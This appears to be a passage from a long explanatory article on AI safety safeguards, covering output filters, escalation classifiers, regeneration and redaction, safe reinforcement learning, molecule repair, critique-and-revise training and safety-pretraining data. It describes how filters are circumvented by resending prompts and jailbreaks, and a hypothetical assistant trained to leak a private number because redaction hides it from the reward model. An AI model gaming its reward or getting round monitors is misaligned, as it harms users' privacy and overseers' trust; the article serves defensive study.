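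OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had higher recall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but also more false positives. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the outside evaluator SecureBio, which ran the model with its safeguards on, using biology requests that SecureBio had sorted into harmful and benign. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for Sol, and 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic should be far lower than 4.7%, because SecureBio's requests were all about biology.

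### How escalation reduces the cost

In Anthropic's trial on a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, or 55,000 per million, and nearly all of them were harmless. The second stage cleared all but about 500 of those 55,000, which meant clearing about 99% of the harmless exchanges it received. That is a far looser requirement than a 0.05% false-positive rate on all traffic, although the exchanges that reach the second stage are the hardest to judge.

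Escalation also lets developers set a low threshold for the probe, so that it misses fewer violations. The second stage receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it cannot catch violations that the probe misses. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, the two together catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

Similar arithmetic explains the savings in computing. Suppose running the stronger classifier on all traffic takes 100 units of computing. In the third design in the table, the first stage was a model about a third of that size, and it escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total is 33 + 10, or 43 units. A probe that uses almost no computing and escalates 5.5% of traffic needs about 5.5 units in total. This is roughly an eighth of what the third design needs, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues measured.

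### What happens to a flagged reply

Anthropic now often passes flagged requests to another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe and a classifier for cybersecurity, modelled on Constitutional Classifiers. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests they flag. Flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

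The user sees a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or choose another model. Developers who use Claude through its API don't get automatic switching unless they set it up. Without it, their program receives a code indicating that the model stopped.

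In terms of the earlier formulas, a handover resembles repair, because the probability of Fable's rejected replies moves to replies from Opus. False positives also do less harm, because the 500 harmless users in the example get a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic calling this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

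This may be why Anthropic could accept such broad filters. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the earlier filter refused.

Weaker answers still reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point loss on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, caused by cybersecurity safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The fallback model also needs good safeguards. paddo notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model.

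OpenAI relies more on blocking. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes. If the activations suggest harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs, then either blocks the reply or resumes it. All conversations also go through a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier finds those related to biology or cybersecurity. A second model, trained to reason about safety rules, then compares them with a list of threats and blocks high-risk replies.

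Another monitor covers Astra's work as an agent, when it uses software tools on a user's behalf. It runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. Withholding a reply before anyone reads it prevents its harm, but stopping an agent doesn't restore a file it has already deleted.

### Blocking, redaction and regeneration compared

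A block is at least obvious to the user. Redaction works well when the violation is confined to a few words, such as a phone number, but poorly for weapon instructions, where the harm is spread across many steps. Removing the most alarming sentence could leave most of a usable method, and a reader might work out the missing step from the rest.

Regeneration gives the user an ordinary-looking answer after a longer wait, but it also gives the filter more chances to miss a harmful reply. Suppose that, for some prompt, the model writes a harmful reply 90% of the time, and the filter catches 90% of harmful replies and passes every safe one. If the system stops after blocking the first reply, the user gets a harmful reply 9% of the time. If it regenerates until a reply passes, each attempt has a 9% chance of producing a harmful reply that passes and a 10% chance of producing a safe one, so the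 user gets a harmful reply 0.09/0.19, or 47%, of the time. This assumes that the filter's errors are independent across attempts. If the filter makes the same mistake every time, regenerating may add less risk.

A user can get the same effect by resending a blocked prompt. To limit this, a company has to track repeated flags from the same account. If an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it to automated or human review, and can then suspend the account or make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from that user.

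Most chatbots send text to the user as the model writes it, so a filter that flags unsafe text late can't take back what the user has already read. According to Anthropic's help page on Fable, when the filter blocks a reply partway through, customers pay for the text they received before the block. OpenAI's pause limits the leak to text sent before the first alarm. A system can prevent such leaks entirely by holding back the whole reply until the check is complete, but this delays the reply. Holding back the output is more practical for images, since the user has to wait for a finished picture anyway. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks the final image before the user sees it.

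A system that regenerates unsafe replies has to hold back the whole draft. Otherwise, the user may see the start of a harmful reply followed by a safe one. Redaction needs a shorter delay, just long enough to recognize a phone number, for example, before sending its first digit.

Auditors can easily investigate a blocked reply if the company stores the prompt, the draft, the scores and the verdict. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company's blocks on biology content also trigger an automated review, followed by a human one when needed. For redaction, auditors need both the original and edited text, so the log has to contain the private data that the filter removed. For regeneration, the log has to include the discarded drafts so that auditors can distinguish a model that fails nine times out of ten from one that never fails.

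Such records can conflict with customers' privacy. In June 2026, thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users had to allow 30 days of data retention to use Fable. OpenAI keeps its agreements not to store some customers' data, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped an agent.

Users can help find false positives, but only if they know that a filter has acted. According to a passage in Fable 5's June 2026 system card that Simon Willison highlighted, Anthropic had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests to help build advanced language models, without telling the user or switching to another model. By September, Anthropic's help page listed a narrow set of such requests among those that trigger a visible switch to another model.

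### The model behind the filter

As in the pharmacy example, a filter leaves the model unchanged. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

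One advantage of output filters is that a company can fix them without retraining the model. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier in July 2026, after US export controls had taken it off the market. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in more than 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the jailbreak that prompted the controls. paddo writes that the model's weights were unchanged.

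Unsafe outputs that a filter misses reach the user, so OpenAI also trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and tests those refusals with the filters off. If the model answers 10% of dangerous requests and the filter misses 10% of dangerous answers, only 1% of dangerous requests get an answer through, provided the two fail independently. If both learned from the same examples, they may miss the same requests, and the true figure could be close to 10%. To reduce this overlap, OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

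Once a developer trains on filtered logs, the filter does affect the weights, though not always as intended. In the base-rate example, only one harmful reply remains among the 999,491 exchanges that pass. But the logs contain no example of how to decline the nine harmful requests that the filter caught, so training on them may do little to change the model's behaviour on similar prompts. The logs also lack the 500 harmless exchanges that the filter flagged. If 400 of those came from 1,000 conversations about virology, the next model would train on 40% fewer virology examples. If the system instead handed flagged exchanges to a fallback model, the logs would contain that model's answers, and the new model would learn to imitate an older one on virology.

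Using the blocked exchanges as examples of bad behaviour would be worse, since about 98% of them are harmless. A model trained to avoid them all would mostly learn to refuse legitimate questions. A developer would first have to review the blocked exchanges, perhaps with human experts. The developer could then use the confirmed violations as prompts to train the model on revised replies or teach it to give a safe partial answer.

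Training the model on the logs can also make the filter less accurate. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. A probe built for the old weights may need retraining before it can reliably monitor the new model.

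## Learning from repaired outputs

Repairs made during training affect what the generator learns, unlike a filter on finished replies. The generator may learn to produce the corrected version itself, or it may keep making the mistake because the repair step always fixes it.

The most direct evidence comes from safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to control a machine, ideally without crashing it. The candidate is an action, such as a motor setting, and the program's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A safeguard checks each action before the machine carries it out.

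### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts safeguards with hard guarantees into three types. Suppose an action is a number from −3 to 3, and only actions from −1 to 1 are currently safe.

Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either supplied by a backup controller or drawn at random from the safe actions. The replacement need not resemble the original. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Action masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions. With a finite list of actions, this works like masking tokens. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range, which here means dividing every number by 3.

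| Proposed action | Replacement (backup action 0) | Projection | Masking by shrinking the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shrinking the range changes safe proposals too, but distinct proposals remain distinct. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary, so many different proposals can lead to the same action. If the upper limit is 1 and 40% of the policy's proposals lie above it, the machine executes exactly 1 at least 40% of the time.

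All three methods need a checker that never passes an unsafe action, although it may flag some safe ones. Building one requires a model of the machine and the disturbances it may encounter. Nobody has an equivalent model for a rule such as "no instructions for a weapon".

Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. Learners without a safeguard still broke the safety limits after their performance levelled off, while those with a safeguard never did. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions produced the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection.

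The results also depended on what the learner recorded after a correction, when the executed action differed from the one it had proposed. It can record the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned, which resembles Baldwinian repair, or record the executed action instead, which resembles Lamarckian repair. It can also record the proposed action with a penalty for needing a correction, either alone or alongside a second record of the executed action.

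The penalty worked best for both replacement and projection. It gave the fewest interventions and the highest reward, which even exceeded the average for learners without a safeguard. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement moves the action further than projection does, to one the policy would rarely have chosen. Some algorithms are built on the assumption that their training data come from the current policy, and such records violate it.

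They recommend a backup controller with a penalty as a simple and effective choice. But both tasks are small, and in both the machine does well by staying near a stable position that is also safe. The ranking could change in tasks where good performance requires operating close to the safety limit.

### Action aliasing

Suppose actions above 1 are unsafe, the best action is 0.8, and executing action a earns a reward of −(a − 0.8)². If a learner proposes either 1.2 or 3, the action is projected to 1 and earns −0.04. When different proposals lead to the same executed action like this, it is called action aliasing. The learner can't tell from the rewards that 1.2 was closer to a good action, and a learner proposing 3 sees no change in reward if it tries 2.9.

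A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the signal. A common choice is the squared distance:

score = reward − w × (proposed action − executed action)².

With w = 1, the proposal of 1.2 scores −0.08, 2.9 scores −3.65 and 3 scores −4.04. Each step towards the safe range now improves the score. Once the proposals fall below 1, the penalty disappears and the ordinary reward guides the learner to 0.8.

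A constant penalty of 0.5 would give every unsafe proposal −0.54. The learner could still discover that safe actions score better, but only by trying one, since the penalty doesn't indicate which direction leads to a safe action. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, even a constant penalty improved training.

Replacement causes aliasing too. If the backup action is 0, proposals of 1.2 and 3 both receive the reward for 0. Aliasing alone therefore can't explain why projection did worse in the benchmark. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection also leaves the machine at the edge of what is safe. Few safe actions may remain at the next step, so one correction tends to lead to more.

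### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to include projection in training. In the first, the safeguard is part of the environment. If the learner proposes 3 and the safeguard corrects it to 1, the learner sees the result of 1 as the environment's response to 3. In the second, the safeguard is the last step of the policy, so the policy outputs 1, and the training algorithm calculates how changing the proposal would change the corrected action.

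In theory, the two approaches have the same best achievable performance, because the sequence of proposal, correction and outcome is identical. They differ only in whether the correction counts as part of the learner or part of the world it acts in. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that some algorithms, including A2C, make exactly the same updates either way. A2C draws its actions at random and learns how good each situation is, without scoring individual actions.

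The approaches differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy gives one fixed action for each situation. TD3 trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the total future reward of an action, then adjusts the policy to raise that prediction.

If the safeguard is part of the environment, a perfect critic predicts the same value for every action above 1, so its slope there is zero and gives the policy no direction in which to change. A real critic's approximation errors can leave enough slope to move the policy back towards safety.

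If the safeguard is part of the policy, improving the critic does not restore the missing training signal. The executed action is the smaller of the proposal and 1, so a small change to a proposal above 1 has zero effect on the executed action. In the example, the reward's slope at 1 is −0.4, which correctly indicates that a lower action would be better. But training multiplies this slope by zero, so the policy doesn't change.

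With several motors, projection removes only the part of the signal that points straight out of the safe region, so the learner can still improve along the boundary. At a corner, where several limits meet, projection removes the signal in more directions.

The remedies also differ. When the safeguard is part of the environment, developers can subtract the squared-distance penalty from the reward. When it is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't remove the multiplication by zero, so earlier researchers added the distance directly to the policy's training loss. This pushes the proposal to the boundary of the safe region but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future corrections and can move the policy well inside the region, where later corrections are less likely.

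They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot navigating around obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tried four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. With TD3 and no remedy, the environment version did clearly better than the policy version on every task except the pendulum, and some runs of the policy version never converged. With the remedies, the better of the two policy versions did at least as well as the penalized environment version on every task, but took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

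The results below show how much the effect of a penalty varied when the safeguard was in the environment. Returns are total rewards, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task and algorithm | Corrections, no penalty | Return, no penalty | Penalty weight | Corrections, with penalty | Return, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194 | −49 | 2 | 46 | −43 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170 | −177 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −25 |
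| Building, TD3 | 17 | −16 | 1 | 0 | −23 |
| Obstacles, A2C | 57 | −19 | 1 | 100 | −50 |

Without a penalty, the quadrotor learner learned to fly fairly well but depended heavily on its safeguard, which made 194 corrections per run. Adding the penalty reduced corrections by about three-quarters and slightly improved the flying, although the number of corrections varied widely between runs.

The penalty helped the A2C pendulum learner even more, but only at the right strength. When Markgraf and colleagues raised the weight from 0.5 to 2, the return fell back to −156. Designers of evolutionary algorithms face the same calibration problem.

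In the building task, the penalized learner no longer needed any corrections but managed temperature and electricity costs less well. The number of corrections therefore measures how much a learner depends on them, not how well it performs the task. In the obstacle task, the penalty led to more corrections and worse performance. An obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so a short path has to pass close to it. Markgraf and colleagues point to how hard it is to weigh the task against safety in this setting.

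A learner doesn't always come to depend on corrections when there is no penalty for them. The TD3 pendulum learner averaged only 0.01 corrections per run without a penalty, and a penalty weight of 2 worsened its return from −12 to −45.

### Notations that cannot express an invalid molecule

Chemists who use generative models to write molecules as text face the same choice. In SMILES, the standard notation for molecules, letters stand for atoms, brackets enclose branches and matching numbers mark rings. *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedding Strings (SELFIES) library* (2023) gives two examples of invalid strings: `C(CC`, which has an unclosed bracket, and `CO=C`, which gives an oxygen atom three bonds, making the molecule unstable.

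A system that generates molecules as strings can discard invalid strings, correct them, or avoid them by using SELFIES, a notation in which every string stands for a molecule that respects the limits on chemical bonds. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (2022) compares a SELFIES string to a small program that builds a molecule when it runs. The rules for running the program depend on what it has built so far. For example, if a symbol specifies a double bond but the previous atom can form only a single one, the result is a single bond.

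A notation that is valid by construction has a repair rule built into its decoder. This rule causes a form of aliasing. Where only a single bond fits, the symbols for a single bond and a double bond produce the same molecule, so checking the finished molecule can't show which symbol the model wrote.

Guaranteeing valid outputs can worsen a model's performance on other measures. *Keeping it Simple*, a 2021 comparison of language models for molecules, found that a model trained on SELFIES produced more valid, unique and novel molecules than one trained on SMILES, but the SMILES model matched the distribution of the training molecules more closely. According to the paper, this is likely because the SELFIES grammar is harder to overfit, which would account for both the novelty and the poorer match.

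In *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write molecules from descriptions, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Using SMILES, it wrote a valid string 89.9% of the time and exactly the right molecule 28.0% of the time. Using SELFIES, every string was valid after software removed symbols that don't exist in the notation, but only 17.9% were exactly right. GPT-4 had probably seen far more SMILES in its training data, so the difference may not be due to the notations themselves.

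A notation can also reduce errors without repairing them. DeepSMILES writes rings and branches differently from SMILES, which prevents some errors but doesn't guarantee validity. In *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations*, 54.2% of DeepSMILES predictions were valid, compared with 43.5% for SMILES. Among the valid predictions, similarity to the right answer was almost the same, at 0.66 for DeepSMILES and 0.67 for SMILES, so the extra valid outputs were about as good as the others. If invalid predictions count as zero, the averages are about 0.36 for DeepSMILES and 0.29 for SMILES.

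### The case for discarding invalid molecules

Michael Skinnider, a researcher at Ludwig Princeton, argued in a 2024 paper that invalid SMILES benefit chemical language models. According to Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link*, Skinnider found that invalid outputs tend to be ones the model gave a low probability, so discarding them also removes many of its worst outputs. Forcing every output to be valid hampers learning and limits which molecules the model explores.

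Suppose 90 of every 100 strings are likely under the model, and 99% of those are valid. The other 10 are unlikely, and 40% of those are valid. After the system discards the invalid strings, about 89 likely and 4 unlikely ones remain, so the unlikely share falls from 10% to about 4%. Repairing the invalid strings instead would keep it at 10%. Discarding is better if the unlikely strings are mostly mistakes. If some are rare but useful molecules, discarding loses those too, just as the biased checker lost output B.

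The argument therefore depends on whether invalid strings contain anything worth saving, which correction methods can help to test.

SmiSelf, a method from Tao and colleagues, uses SELFIES only for repair. The language model writes ordinary SMILES, and if a string is invalid, a tolerant parser skips errors such as an extra closing bracket and builds a draft of the molecule. The software converts this draft to SELFIES, whose rules remove any impossible bonds, and then back to a SMILES string that is always valid.

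When Tao and colleagues applied SmiSelf to GPT-4's answers, the share of exactly right molecules rose only from 28.0% to 28.2%. Per 1,000 answers, the method repaired 101 invalid strings, and about 2 of them became the right molecule. About 280 of the 899 strings that were already valid were right. An invalid string was thus a strong sign that GPT-4 had also got the molecule wrong, which supports Skinnider's argument.

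A second test gave the opposite result. Tao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a few examples of acrylates, a class of molecules used to make plastics, and asked for 100 more. Only 23 of the strings it produced were valid, and 19 of those were acrylates. After repair, all 100 were valid and 83 were acrylates. Of the 77 repaired strings, 64 were acrylates, or 83%, the same rate as for the originally valid strings. Discarding the invalid strings would have lost those 64 acrylates without improving accuracy.

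The difference probably comes from how precise the request was. A repair that changes one bond usually gives the wrong answer when only one is correct, but the result can easily still fit a request for a broad class. The acrylate test was small, so the exact match between the two rates may be chance.

Repair with SmiSelf also brought the molecules generated from descriptions closer to the distribution of real ones, by one measure. The Fréchet ChemNet Distance, which measures how far apart the two distributions are, fell from 0.41 to 0.31. The drop may be due more to the mix of prompts than to the quality of the repairs. The measure ignores invalid strings, so before repair it left out about a tenth of the descriptions, which were probably the hardest.

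### Correctors trained on a model's own mistakes

SmiSelf follows fixed rules, but a neural network can also learn to make corrections. *UnCorrupt SMILES* describes an early network that translates invalid strings into valid ones. In *ChemFixer*, Park, Song and Lee (2025) trained a later one on mistakes that a generator had actually made.

They first trained a generator to reproduce known molecules. Whenever it produced an invalid string, they stored the string with the molecule it was supposed to reproduce. They left out mistakes from early training, which were less realistic. The corrector learned the notation by filling in hidden symbols, then learned to turn each stored mistake into its intended molecule.

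Park and colleagues applied the corrector to that generator and, without further training, to five others. It fixed between 46% and 72% of their invalid strings. For the least reliable generator, this raised validity from 92.7% to 97.9%.

Park and colleagues also compared 5,000 corrected molecules from each generator with 5,000 ordinary ones. The corrected molecules were slightly further from real molecules for all six generators. For one, the Fréchet ChemNet Distance was 0.266 for the ordinary molecules and 0.299 for the corrected ones. The researchers conclude that correction preserves the distribution, which is fair because the differences are small. But all six differences go in the direction that Skinnider's argument implies.

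ChemFixer and SmiSelf, like output filters, leave the generator unchanged. That is acceptable if the corrector takes little compute to run on every output. To improve the generator, developers have to train it on the corrections.

### Critique-and-revise training

For text, the best-known way to learn from repaired outputs is critique-and-revise training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI. A model drafts a reply to a prompt that is likely to produce a bad one, criticizes the draft in light of a written principle, and rewrites it to address the criticism. It may repeat the critique and revision with other principles. Developers then fine-tune a model on the original prompt paired with the revised reply.

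Suppose the prompt is a request for the pharmacy's number and the draft contains Fernando's. The critique is that the number may belong to a private person, and the revision is a suggestion to look on the pharmacy's website. The training example contains only the prompt and the revision. A model trained on many such examples should suggest the website without first writing a draft or a critique.

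Training a model on revised replies avoids action aliasing. A reward on a repaired action only measures how well the repaired action did, so the learner has to work out how to change its behavior. A revised reply used as a training target shows the model what it should have written. In evolutionary terms, this is Lamarckian repair, because the corrected version replaces the original.

Fine-tuning on a revision raises its probability but doesn't show the model which part of the draft was wrong. If every revision also adds a polite disclaimer, the model will learn the disclaimer along with the correction. Developers can keep the draft and train on the pair, with the revision as the preferred reply. The model then also learns from the difference between the two, much as it does when a penalty depends on the size of the correction.

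Including the draft and the critique in the target text would be a mistake if the aim is a better first draft. The model would learn to write the bad reply first and fix it afterwards. Its final answers might be good, but they would depend on the repair step.

Learning from repaired outputs depends on the quality of the revisions. Tao and colleagues tested a similar loop for molecules, although they did not train on the results. They gave a language model an invalid string and the description of the molecule, and the model wrote a corrected string. Chemistry software then checked the new string, and the loop repeated if it was still invalid.

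When GPT-3.5 corrected GPT-4's answers, validity rose from 89.9% to 98.1%, but the share of exactly right molecules stayed at 28.0%. The corrections also moved the strings further from the right answers, raising the average number of single-character edits needed to reach them from 17.1 to 22.2. With SmiSelf, the average was 17.7. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's corrections would mostly teach a generator to write valid strings for the wrong molecules.

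A revised reply to a dangerous question can fail in the same way. It may satisfy the principle by being vague or answering an easier question. A model that critiques its own replies may also miss the mistakes it tends to make, as in the self-review experiment by Song and colleagues.

### When repair teaches and when it creates dependence

A model learns to make corrections itself when it is trained on the corrected output, or when its score depends on how much correction its draft needed. If the draft receives the score of the repaired version, the model comes to rely on the repair.

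Suppose a developer trains an assistant by reinforcement learning and runs a redactor on each reply before the reward model scores it. In one draft, the assistant gives Fernando's number, which the redactor replaces with a placeholder. In another, the assistant admits that it doesn't have the pharmacy's number. The reward model may give the first draft 0.7, because the assistant seems to have found something, and the second 0.5. Training then makes the assistant more likely to leak the number, even though the number never reaches the reward model.

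Deducting 0.3 for each redaction would lower the first draft's score to 0.4, below the honest reply's, but deducting only 0.1 would leave it at 0.6, still above. The developer could also score the draft before redaction, but this would help only if the reward model detects the leak.

Masking during training, as in GrammarRL, can hide mistakes from the learner in a similar way.

While the repairer works, people see only correct outputs, so they may not notice that the generator depends on it. To detect this dependence, developers have to record how often the repairer changes an output, as Markgraf and colleagues did, or test the generator with the repairer switched off. The second test is safe for a quadrotor only in a simulator, but it is much easier for a language model because a developer can generate drafts on a fixed set of prompts and count the violations without sending any drafts to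 users.

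## Removing or rewriting unsafe training data

Developers can also reject or repair the text and images a model learns from. They can drop an item that fails a safety check, edit it, or keep it and attach a warning label.

Most leading AI companies do some basic filtering of training data for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how automated filters removed some content from a language model's training data before pretraining and redacted other content, including sensitive personal data.

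Whether it is better to remove or rewrite a document depends partly on how much of it is unsafe. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping whole documents can remove too much good data. As with replies, developers can redact phone numbers but have to rewrite or drop weapon instructions.

### Keeping unsafe text under a label

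Labelling leaves unsafe text in the training data but marks it. In a simple version, a "good" or "bad" marker precedes every sentence, and the model learns which kinds of sentence follow each marker. When the model writes for a user, the software starts the text with the "good" marker.

Let r(x) be the probability that the checker labels text x as good. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | good) = p(x) × r(x) / p(good),

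which is also the formula for rejection with that checker. If learning were exact, a model trained on labelled text and started with "good" would write just what a model trained on filtered text writes. In practice they differ, because the labelled model also picks up facts and patterns of language from the bad sentences. It can still write such sentences too, and anyone who is able to start the text with the "bad" marker will get them.

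An early study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), compared labelling and filtering with a penalty that lowers the probability of each token in a bad sentence, and with two methods that give more weight to better sentences. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal data, and following a style guide for Python code.

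Labelling offered the best balance between clean output and general ability. It reduced the average toxicity score of the model's text to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training. Filtering was always the best or second-best method for avoiding unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability the most, as measured by how far the model's output distribution was from that of a much stronger model. The penalty worked well against offensive text but did little about personal data or code style.

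In these tests, the same checker scored the training text and the outputs, so a model that had learned to avoid only what the checker detects would look safer than it was.

Korbak and colleagues also found that labels worked better when used from the start of training than when added later. A model trained with labels throughout produced text with 0.0013 detected items of personal data per character, compared with 0.0018 for a model trained with labels only in the second half.

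### How Safety Pretraining rewrote the web

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, rewriting and labelling to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first had GPT-4 rate 10,000 text samples for harmfulness, from 0 (safe) to 5, and trained a small classifier on the ratings. They then scored the pretraining text with both the classifier and a general-purpose language model given the same instructions as GPT-4. Each document received the higher of its two scores, which catches more harmful text but causes more false alarms.

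Maini and colleagues left documents with a score of 0 unchanged. For scores of 1 to 3, they had a Llama model rewrite the text in formats such as a podcast or a classroom lesson and add context about why the subject is sensitive. This produced about 100 billion tokens. They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They also turned these refusals into articles about ethics, which they call moral education data.

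One of the paper's examples shows what rewriting can lose. The original web page is about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism. The paper includes only the opening of this conversation, which leaves out the city, the year and the souvenirs.

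Finally, Maini and colleagues tagged unsafe text by inserting a special token at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. They never inserted it in safe text, so the model learns to predict the token when the surrounding text is harmful.

A modified beam search called SafeBeam uses this expectation while the model writes. At each step, it extends several partial replies and checks the probability that the tag would come next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities, then keeps the most likely of the others. Because the tag makes up only about 5% of unsafe text, even a model that recognized such text perfectly would give the tag a probability of only about 5%. These low probabilities are still useful because SafeBeam only ranks the candidates against each other. But ranking can't guarantee a safe reply, because SafeBeam discards only half the candidates even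 when all of them are unsafe.

### What each part contributed

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. All versions did well after instruction tuning that included safety examples. They then fine-tuned each model on school maths problems unrelated to safety and repeated the test. The ordinary model's attack success rate almost quadrupled, to 38.8%, compared with 8.4% for the model trained with the full method.

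They also built up the method step by step and ran the same test after the maths fine-tuning each time.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. The rate fell by 10.2 points when they added the rewritten text, by a further 8.5 with the refusals, 5.1 with moral education and about 12 with the tags. They credit moral education with the largest gain among the data changes, but by these figures it had the smallest. They added the parts in only one order, so the refusals or moral education might have contributed more if added earlier.

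The tags also had to be present from the start of training. When the researchers added them only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate after the maths fine-tuning was about 30%. This agrees with what Korbak and colleagues found for labels in much smaller models.

SafeBeam is part of the software around the model, so anyone who downloads the model can use ordinary decoding instead. The model's safety without SafeBeam therefore matters, and it depends on when the safety data enters training.

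### When to introduce the safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same datasets and model size but varied when the safety interventions began. Their models trained only on safe text until they switched to a mix that included the rewritten text, the refusals and the tags. They switched at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. The model that never switched is equivalent to one trained on filtered data alone.

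With ordinary sampling, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest right after pretraining, and the one that never switched was the least safe. After the maths fine-tuning, the model that switched after 20% did best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has learned basic language and facts.

With SafeBeam, starting immediately was usually best, probably because the model had longer to learn which text goes with the tag. The exception was a test with character strings that an algorithm had optimized to make each model comply, where the models that switched after 20% or 60% resisted better.

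The experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity, because a model that switches earlier is also trained on more safety data. However, safety under ordinary sampling didn't rise steadily with the amount of safety data, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

The schedules also affected factual recall, as measured by TriviaQA. The model trained on the full mix from the start scored 12.7%, while the one trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. Their averages over seven tests of general ability were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%. The TriviaQA gap suggests that rewriting preserved some facts that filtering removed, even if it lost others, such as those about the Duluth postcard.

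### What filtering removes from a model's knowledge

Attack success measures whether a model complies with a harmful request. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning the information needed to answer one. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because output filters and trained refusals are easy to remove from them.

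"Deep Ignorance" describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two technical terms from a list drawn from 24,453 biology papers related to biological threats. It flagged about 35 million documents, or 8.4% of the main pretraining set, and the stronger version of the filter removed all of them.

The weaker version did the same for the main set, but for the final 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a classifier reviewed the documents that the word list had flagged and cleared nearly half of them. Many of the documents that the stronger filter dropped were therefore probably harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

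O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. They first removed 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models had picked the right answer from the options alone. On the rest, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered model 34.7% and the weakly filtered model 33.9%, so removing the extra documents with the strong filter did not lower the score further. In a harder format that didn't show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the weakly filtered model scored 44.7% and the unfiltered one 45.7%.

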